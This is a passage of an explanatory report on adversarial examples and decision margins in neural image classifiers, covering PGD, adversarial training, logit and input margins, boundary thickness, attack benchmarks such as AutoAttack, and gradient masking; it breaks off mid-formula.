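# Decision margins and resistance to adversarial examples in neural networks

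## What is an adversarial example, and what is a margin?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. Even a network that makes almost no mistakes on a standard test set can misclassify nearly every image in it after such changes.

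A picture's margin is its distance from the nearest point at which the network's decision changes. If the margin is large, a small alteration to the picture cannot change the decision. Whether larger margins make networks resistant to adversarial examples depends a good deal on how one defines "margin".

### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A photograph is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. MNIST, an older and easier collection of handwritten digits, has 784 grey values per image.

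A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class from the numbers in its input, and it chooses the class with the highest logit. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal; *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as the points where the decision is tied.

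Calling a change small requires a norm, a rule for measuring its size. The ℓ2 norm is the change's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many other values change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the test allows an attacker to make. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 0.031, or eight steps on the 256-step scale that image files use for brightness. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, counts 98 published robust models for this budget and 20 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two budgets allow quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

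Neither figure comes from a theory of human vision. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) calls the choice of ε arbitrary in general and cites work showing that commonly used values allow changes people can see.

### Discovery, and an explanation from linearity

People attacked learned classifiers well before deep networks. By 2004 researchers had noticed that spammers could get past linear spam filters by adding "good words" to their messages. A decade later, researchers were surprised by how small a change could fool a good image classifier.

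In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a chosen wrong label, and looked for the change r of smallest ℓ2 length that makes the network give x + r that label, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks in general, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until the label changed. This worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. One MNIST network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.54%, but changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel, on the 0-to-1 scale, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise more than four times as large, with a standard deviation of 0.3, made the same network misclassify only 4.3% of the images. On AlexNet,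 a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. Other networks also misclassified many of the images altered for a particular network.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected that explanation in favor of a much simpler one.

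A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η, the sum becomes w·x + w·η. An attacker who may move each input by at most ε can raise the sum most by moving every input the full ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where the weight is negative, so that every contribution is positive. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this raises the sum by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n, so imperceptible changes to thousands of inputs add up to a large change in the sum.

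Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear to be fooled by an attack that treats them as linear, since their designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. The attack they tested, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases) and then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model with two classes, this is exactly the worst possible change when no value may move by more than ε. At ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable to people, the attack raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99% on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with the same ε.

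The damage that one crude step does to a deep network is good evidence for the linear account. Moving an image steadily along the attack direction also produced wrong labels over a long continuous stretch of the path, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. However, the argument shows only that a model can be fragile without any curvature. It does not explain why training should settle on weights that an attacker can exploit in this way. Curvature also matters in practice, since attacks that take several steps and correct for it as they go do more damage than a single step.

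### The attacker's problem and the defender's

The general form of the attack is an optimisation problem. Given an image x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. The usual method is gradient ascent in small steps, known as projected gradient descent or PGD (the "descent" is on the negative of the loss). In the ℓ∞ version each step moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and wherever the total change has left the budget the algorithm pulls it back to the edge. The fast gradient sign method is the same procedure with one large step.

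Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's task in the same terms. The defender picks the weights that make the attacker's best result as poor as possible:

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

This is adversarial training. In practice, the algorithm attacks each batch of training images with PGD, then makes an ordinary weight update on the altered images instead of the originals, and repeats this throughout training. The formula is attractive because it provides a guarantee. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69) for the standard cross-entropy loss, the correct class has more than half the probability at every point within the budget, so no permitted change can alter the decision.

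The guarantee depends on the true maximum of the loss, but PGD finds only some high value. To test whether PGD comes close, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean images and single-step adversarial ones, which cut its error under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the single-step attack at larger budgets, the networks learned to handle only that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

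Two numbers describe the outcome of such training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack within a named budget. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at 8/255. The adversarially trained version had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The single-step attack thus overstates the network's robustness by ten points compared with twenty-step PGD. To make results comparable, researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The top network in a 2021 version of the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard had 92.2% clean accuracy and 66.6% under AutoAttack,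 again at 8/255.

### Two margins

Adversarial training fixes the attacker's budget and considers the most harm an attack can do within it, without explicitly measuring a distance. The link to margins appears when we instead look for the smallest budget that lets an attacker cause a misclassification, since that budget is the input's distance to the decision boundary.

Ding and colleagues define the input margin as the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier gets x + δ wrong. For a correctly classified image, this is the distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. They give a misclassified image a margin of zero, since it is already wrong without any change. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) instead gives such an image a negative margin, whose size is the distance it would have to move for the classifier to get it right. In this report, "margin" without a qualifier means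 the input margin.

The logit margin, by contrast, is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the boundary of the correct class. Computing it takes a single run of the network. The input margin is measured in the units of the image, while the logit margin is measured in the units of the scores. Both are zero at the same points, but their definitions give no fixed conversion between them elsewhere.

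A correctly classified input withstands every change of size ε or less exactly when its input margin exceeds ε, because the margin is the size of the smallest change that causes an error. Robust accuracy at ε against a perfect attacker is therefore the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a margin greater than ε.

In this sense of margin, the statement that larger margins give robustness is therefore true by definition. No experiment could refute it, and for the same reason nobody can learn from it how to build a robust network. The open questions are whether a given method enlarges this margin or only a stand-in such as the logit margin, on which inputs and in which norm it does so, and how to check.

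A classifier's margin can be defined over a single point or over many. The older theory of support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to have large margins, uses the distance of the closest training point. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses the average distance over all points, which can rank classifiers differently. Robust accuracy instead counts the points whose distance exceeds a threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a simple example in which the more robust of two classifiers depends on the budget one expects the attacker to have. At a budget of ε, the first classifier makes no errors and the second errs on half the points. At 2ε, the first errs on every point and the second still errs on only the same half. This happens because the first classifier's margins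 all lie between ε and 2ε, while half of the second's are larger than 2ε.

Several researchers have therefore proposed plotting robust accuracy against ε over the whole range. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced this plot for a stated norm and data distribution, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) was still arguing that it should replace robust accuracy at a single fixed ε. The curve contains the same information as the distribution of margins. In practice it can only be estimated, because computing a network's exact margin is intractable in general. A successful attack proves that the margin is no larger than the change it made to the input, but a failed attack proves nothing about the margin.

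### The linear case, worked through

The margin of a linear classifier has an exact formula, so this uncertainty doesn't arise. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where positive scores mean one class and negative scores the other, and suppose x has a positive score. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, so the attacker has to lower the score by f(x).

How large a drop can a change of size ε cause? The answer is ε times the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value that |w·δ| can take when δ has size at most 1. The score reaches zero when ε times the dual norm equals f(x), and hence

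margin of x = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

If the attacker's changes are measured in ℓ2, the dual norm is also ℓ2, and the smallest successful change runs along w to the boundary. For ℓ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This matches the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the attacker moves every input by the full ε in the harmful direction, so every weight contributes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends the formula to several classes. For each rival class, it divides the gap between the two scores by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. The smallest result is the margin, and the class that gives it may not have the second-highest score.

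For example, a linear classifier for images of CIFAR-10's size has 3,072 inputs. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the weights have an ℓ1 norm of 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. An image with a score of 1 then has an ℓ∞ margin of 1/30.72, about 0.033, or 8.3/255. The worst change permitted by the usual budget of 8/255 lowers the score to about 0.04, so the classification stays the same, but a budget of 9/255 is enough to change it. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 0.01 × √3,072, about 0.554, which gives an ℓ2 margin of about 1.80.

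Compare a second classifier that puts a single weight of 0.554 on one colour value of one pixel and ignores the rest. At a score of 1 it has the same ℓ2 margin, 1.80. Its ℓ1 norm is also 0.554, however, so that its ℓ∞ margin is 1.80 as well, 55 times that of the first classifier and more than the whole range of a pixel value. Anyone who measured only ℓ2 margins would rate the two as equal. (The second one would be useless for telling cats from ships, of course, and spreading weight over many pixels is what makes the first kind of classifier accurate.)

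Random noise as large as the smallest successful attack is very unlikely to make the first classifier err. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 0.033 at random, with equal probability, the noise has the same ℓ∞ size as that attack and, because all the weights are equal in magnitude, the same ℓ2 length. But its contributions to the score mostly cancel. The change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.0326 × 0.554, or about 0.018, whereas an error requires a drop of 1. That drop is about 55 standard deviations, a ratio equal to the square root of 3,072.

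The square root in this example reflects a more general result. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that in d dimensions a change in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as the ℓ2 margin to alter a linear classifier's decision. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve little enough, and their measurements on deep image networks agreed well with it. A network can therefore withstand heavy noise, as the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues did, even when every image is very close to the boundary, so a test with random noise reveals little about the worst case. An attacker can exploit this gap even with a limited choice of directions. If the attacker can search only a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, then by the theorem for linear classifiers the smallest successful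 change is about ten times the margin, which would still be hard to see in many images.

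## Does a large gap between class scores mean that the boundary is far away?

In a linear classifier, every image's margin is its score divided by the same number, so an image with twice the score of another is twice as far from the boundary. In a deep network, the divisor varies between images and between networks, and it can't be calculated from the scores alone. A single run of the network therefore doesn't show how easily an attacker could change its decision.

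### Scores have no fixed scale

Suppose we multiply all the weights and biases in the last layer of a trained network by ten. Every logit becomes ten times as large, and so does the logit margin of every image. The class with the highest logit stays the same for every input, so the boundary has not moved and every image is as far from it as before.

The network's apparent confidence, however, changes a lot. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. With two classes, it gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two logits. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, although an attacker needs to make the same change to the image in both cases.

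### Dividing the gap by its slope

What matters is how fast the gap shrinks as the image changes. Let g(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one rival class. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient of the gap with respect to the image. Near x the network therefore behaves like a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights, and the linear formula gives a first-order estimate:

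margin of x ≈ g(x) / (dual norm of ∇g(x)).

With several rival classes, the estimate is the smallest of these ratios.

A network with a larger gap between class scores can have a smaller estimated margin, because the estimate divides the gap by the dual norm of its gradient. Suppose two networks classify the same image. If the first has a gap of 10 and a gradient with a dual norm of 100, its estimated margin is 10/100 = 0.1. If the second has a gap of 2 and a gradient with a dual norm of 4, its estimated margin is 2/4 = 0.5. Rescaling the last layer does not change this ratio, because it multiplies the gap and the gradient by the same factor. Some training methods try to enlarge the ratio directly.

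The estimate relies on the slope staying the same all the way to the boundary. Suppose that along the attacker's path the gap after a distance t is 1 − t − 10t². At the start the gap is 1 and the slope has size 1, so the estimate is 1. But the gap falls increasingly fast and reaches zero at t = 0.27, so the estimate is almost four times the true distance. If the gap flattens out on the way, the estimate is too small.

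Saturation causes larger errors. A function saturates where it levels off, so its gradient is almost zero even though a steep drop may be a short distance away. This can happen inside a network, in units whose output levels off for large inputs, and it always happens to probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, if a two-class classifier has a linear score of 10, the estimated distance to the boundary is exact when we compute it from the score. But if we use the difference between the two probabilities, the estimate is too large by a factor of sinh(10)/10, or about 1,100, because the probabilities are almost flat around the image.

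### A guarantee from the steepest possible slope

We can turn the estimate into a guarantee by replacing the slope at x with an upper bound on the slope everywhere. Suppose the map F from inputs to logits has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing the input by a vector δ of ℓ2 length ‖δ‖ moves the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖.

How much of the gap between two classes can such a movement close? The attacker gains most when the correct class's logit falls and the rival's rises by equal amounts, with all the others staying put. If the logit vector moves a distance r in this way, each of the two logits changes by r/√2, because the squares of the two changes have to add up to r². The gap then shrinks by 2r/√2 = √2·r. A change to the image of length ‖δ‖ can therefore close the gap by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. An attacker has to close a gap at least as large as the logit margin, whichever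 rival class wins, so

input margin ≥ logit margin / (√2·L).

With a logit margin of 4 and L = 10, the input margin is at least 4/(10√2), or about 0.28 in ℓ2. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corresponding ℓ∞ guarantee is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55, so it is only about 0.005, or 1.3/255.

Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both the logit margin and L by ten, so the bound stays the same. Its weakness is that L has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space. The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply the constants of the separate layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *ROBY* that the result is usually loose. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, and the guarantee for a logit margin of 4 drops to about 0.003. The true distance to the boundary may be far larger, because the change that one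 layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most.

One remedy is to look for a constant that holds only near the image in question. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is a closed formula for networks with one hidden layer, which researchers found hard to extend to deeper networks. The other is a method called CLEVER, which estimates the local constant statistically, but the estimate can be too low, and then the guarantee is lost. Another remedy is to build networks whose constant is small by design.

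### When logit margins do rank images by vulnerability

A less demanding use of the logit margin is to rank images by input margin within a single network, without estimating the distances themselves. This works if the images with the smallest logit margins also have the smallest input margins. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the ranking, because it leaves the order of the logit margins unchanged.

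Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if the input margin and the logit margin rank all inputs in the same order. (They measure the logit margin from the class the network chose, whether or not it is correct, and the input margin to the nearest change of decision.) They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs with a cutoff on the logit margin. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every budget ε some cutoff separates the inputs that an attacker can flip within ε from the rest. If it is not, then the two margins rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. When ε equals the smaller input margin of that pair, any cutoff that catches the vulnerable input also flags the safe one.

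The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, so the more interesting question is whether real networks come close to having the property. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All 32 had been trained for robustness, mostly by adversarial training. They estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. To check the estimates, they took the share of images that were classified correctly and had an estimated margin above 8/255, and compared it with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for the CIFAR-100 networks.

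They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two orders agree. It is the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the orders agree on 87.5% of pairs. The false alarm rate below is the share of safe images that a cutoff flags as vulnerable when it catches 95% of the vulnerable ones at 8/255.

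| Networks | Kendall's τ | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 83% |

For most of these networks, the logit margin is a good though imperfect guide to which images are vulnerable. The correlation was also strong for five ImageNet networks (0.63 to 0.78), which classify a much larger collection of photographs, and for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks (0.66 to 0.80).

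The cutoffs also show how much the scale of the logits varies between networks. For one CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training, the cutoff that catches 95% of vulnerable images is a logit margin of 11.04. For another network with the same ResNet-18 architecture, it is 1.20. An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as vulnerable in the first network and safe in the second. The network with the larger cutoff is also less robust, with a robust accuracy of 37% against 51%.

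Both exceptions come from methods designed to enlarge input margins directly, so logits may be a poor guide to input margins in networks trained this way. But two networks are too few to establish a cause, and the ℓ2 version of Ding and colleagues' method had a fairly high τ of 0.66. Low robustness does not explain the exceptions, since Xu and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the group.

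A small Lipschitz constant would not ensure margin consistency, because it limits only how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary. With L = 10, one image could have a logit margin of 4 at a distance of 0.3 while another has a logit margin of 1 at a distance of 2. Both images satisfy the bound, but the one with the larger logit margin is closer to the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a common factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. These layers turn the image into a list of features, which the last layer classifies linearly, so the linear formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in feature space. If all pairs of weight vectors are about equally far apart, this distance is roughly proportional to the logit margin. Using the exact distance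 instead of the logit margin made little difference in the experiments, raising the worst network's τ only from 0.28 to 0.32. Most of that network's margin inconsistency must therefore come from the earlier layers, where distances between images become distances between features.

The features of the two exceptional networks retained some of the missing information. The researchers trained a small additional network to predict input margins from the features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with adversarial attacks. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, and reduced the false alarm rates to 51% and 33%.

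Such a ranking could considerably reduce the computation needed. The researchers attacked only 500 images to find a suitable cutoff, and could then estimate quite accurately the robust accuracy of the strongly margin-consistent networks over the whole test set. However, the cutoff does not guarantee that any particular image is robust, and the evidence comes from ordinary test images. The altered images that FAB found did have very small logit margins, as expected for images that lie almost on the boundary, but an attacker who knows about the cutoff can keep changing the image until the wrong class leads by a wide gap. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such inputs to future work.

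Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to medical imaging in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*. They classified 143 microscope slides of lung tumours into subtypes and gave slides with small logit margins extra weight during training. With this and two additional loss terms, their best network reached an accuracy of 95.9%, up from 91.7% with the standard loss alone. As evidence of margin consistency, they report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the logit margin and the margin in feature space, but both margins come from the same logits. They report no input margins measured by attack, so the result does not show whether slides with large logit margins are hard to attack.

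### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, argue that the margin itself is the wrong thing to measure. They propose boundary thickness, which describes how gradually a network passes from one class to another. Take an image that the network assigns to class i and a second point that it assigns to class j, and draw the straight line between them. At each point on the line, compute the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The thickness is the length of the part of the line where this difference lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many such pairs:

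thickness = average of [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ × (share of the line from x_r to x_s where α < p_i − p_j < β) ].

Most of their experiments use α = 0 and β = 0.75, with a training image as x_r and the result of an ℓ2 attack that pushes x_r towards a randomly chosen class as x_s. The margin is the special case where α is 0, β is 1 and x_s is the nearest point on the boundary, so the whole line counts and its length is the distance to the boundary.

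Yang and colleagues argue against the margin partly with a drawing of two classifiers that have the same margin, of which the one with the thicker boundary is more robust. They define a classifier's margin as the smallest margin of any point in the dataset. Two classifiers can share that minimum while nearly all the other points are much farther from the boundary in one than in the other. Their robust accuracy can therefore differ even if it is defined as the share of images whose margin exceeds the budget. The drawing is a fair objection to summarising a classifier by its worst point, but not to using the margins of individual images.

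In a second example, two classes of points lie in the squares of a chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between squares and many added dimensions of noise. Each square also sits slightly up or down along a third axis. As this shift grew from 0.01 to 0.08, the network switched abruptly from following the chessboard pattern to separating squares by height. With a shift of 0.05, a boundary that runs between two squares at different heights is less than 0.1 from their points. This boundary is thin, but the margins are small too, so the example gives no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

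The experiment on real networks is stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the penalties on large weights, the length of training and the masking of parts of images. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller drop in robust accuracy from training to test images. Neither the minimum margin, which was almost zero for every network, nor the average margin distinguished the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

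But the researchers only approximated the average margin in this comparison, by measuring the distance to the boundary along the direction of an attack. They describe this as effectively the thickness with β set to 1. A line towards a randomly chosen class often misses the nearest part of the boundary, by an amount that may differ between networks. An average also gives little indication of how many images are farther from the boundary than a given attack budget, and in overfitted networks, distances from training images can be a poor guide to distances from test images. The experiment shows that thickness predicts robust accuracy better than this average, which is a poor predictor. This is consistent with the definitions, under which networks with the same distribution of margins on test images are equally robust.

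Thickness also fails the rescaling test. Take the two-class linear classifier from the previous section, whose weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, and an image with a score of 1 and an ℓ2 margin of 1.80. Along the shortest path to the boundary, the difference between the probabilities never exceeds 0.46, so the whole path counts and the thickness on the image's side is also 1.80. After we multiply the weights and bias by ten, the difference exceeds 0.75 for most of the path, and only the last 0.35 counts. The thickness has shrunk by a factor of five, although the boundary has not moved and every attack needs the same change as before. Yang and colleagues also note that a function that swings back and forth between two classes along a line can have the same thickness there as one that changes smoothly once, even though the oscillating function is easier to attack. This is one reason they measure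 thickness along the direction of an attack.

Their own training results suggest that thickness alone gives limited protection. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels, produced thicker boundaries than ordinary training, but a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a robust accuracy of only 2.0% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Blending some of the images with pure noise thickened the boundary further and raised robust accuracy to 11.7%, still far below the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues had reached with adversarial training under the same number of steps and the same budget.

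## How is a margin measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

Finding the exact margin of an image in a deep network requires proving that no smaller change to the image alters the decision, and the number of cases to rule out grows very quickly with the size of the network. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and output zero for negative ones. As long as the same units stay active, the network is linear and the formula for linear classifiers applies. But 300 ReLU units have up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, and the network can compute a different linear function for each combination.

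Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that computing the exact margin is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. Exact methods exist for ReLU networks, but according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, they could need a few hours for one input to a network of a few hundred neurons. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has several hundred thousand neurons. For networks of that size, researchers look for bounds on the margin instead.

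### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose three attacks on the same image find successful changes of size 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The margin is then at most 0.5, the smallest of the three. If someone also proves that no change of size 0.2 or less can alter the decision, the margin lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Better attacks or proofs may narrow that range. Until they do, nobody knows whether the image is safe from an attacker who can make changes of size up to 0.3.

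Robust accuracy also has lower and upper bounds. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes a small five-layer network that is proved robust on 32.24% of the test images at 8/255 and withstands AutoAttack on 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Most networks on the leaderboard have no certified radii (distances within which a prediction is proved not to change), so their published robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

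### Searching for the nearest boundary point

PGD tests an image at one fixed budget and does not favor smaller successful changes over larger ones within it. A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest successful change. One run gives an upper bound on each image's margin, and together these bounds give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. Each step replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, until the decision changes. DeepFool is fast, but because each step doesn't account for the distance to the original image, it can cross the boundary farther from that image than necessary.

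FAB corrects this drift. At each step it does the following:

1. It approximates the boundary with each rival class by a flat surface and picks the surface closest to the current point.
2. It finds the points on this surface nearest to the current point and nearest to the original image, keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross the boundary.
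3. If the decision has changed, it records the distance if it is the shortest so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image, and continues from there.

At the end, FAB looks for a closer boundary crossing on the line between the original image and the best result. It can also repeat the whole search from random starting points.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. In ℓ2, the average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool overestimated robust accuracy by 91.4 percentage points relative to the best attack. On a subset of ImageNet, however, PGD did slightly better than FAB in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Since no attack is best on every network, a careful test uses several.

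### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a test designed to work without being tuned for each new defence.

The first two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio). The DLR loss divides the gap between two logits by another difference between logits, so rescaling all the logits doesn't change it. This second version targets each of nine wrong classes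 in turn.

The third attack is FAB, which is also aimed at nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random component. For all but one of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the original researchers had used an attack that needed far more computation, and the two figures differed by only 0.03 points.

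RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare networks. Its leaderboard records each network's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved against it. The last figure determines the ranking. The leaderboard also marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. Once a test becomes standard, people may design defences that happen to defeat it, so RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit results from attacks designed for particular defences.

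### Combining minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack includes a minimum-norm attack, but its overall result is a single number at one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) combines minimum-norm attacks to estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. It runs seven attacks on each image and keeps the smallest successful change that any of them finds.

Running the full pool of attacks takes a lot of computation, so they searched for combinations that need less. Their algorithm repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack improves the estimate most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combinations on 17 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

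With 12,000 queries per image, the combination came at least as close to the full pool's curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 test networks in ℓ1 (which sums the sizes of the changes to all values), on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. For this comparison, the researchers ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and interpolated between them. The combination's advantage was smaller at the single budgets that RobustBench uses. In ℓ2 it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. In ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack therefore remains a good test at the budget for which most people use it.

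The choice of budget affected the rankings considerably. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places as the budget varied.

The researchers also propose a way to save computation. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one, because further queries can only lower its curve. The comparison correctly predicts which network would score lower in the full test. It doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound, which a stronger attack might lower. Proving that would require a lower bound for the established network.

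Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, and the researchers acknowledge that the method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure them.

### How gradient masking inflates a margin

An attack can fail because the boundary is far away or because the gradients give it no useful direction. The second case is called gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, applies the term to any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms, for example by making it very small, noisy or point in the wrong direction. The designer may not have intended this. The boundary stays close to the image, but the attack finds only distant parts of it or none at all, so the measured margin is much too large.

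Large logits are enough to cause masking. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −p ∇g,

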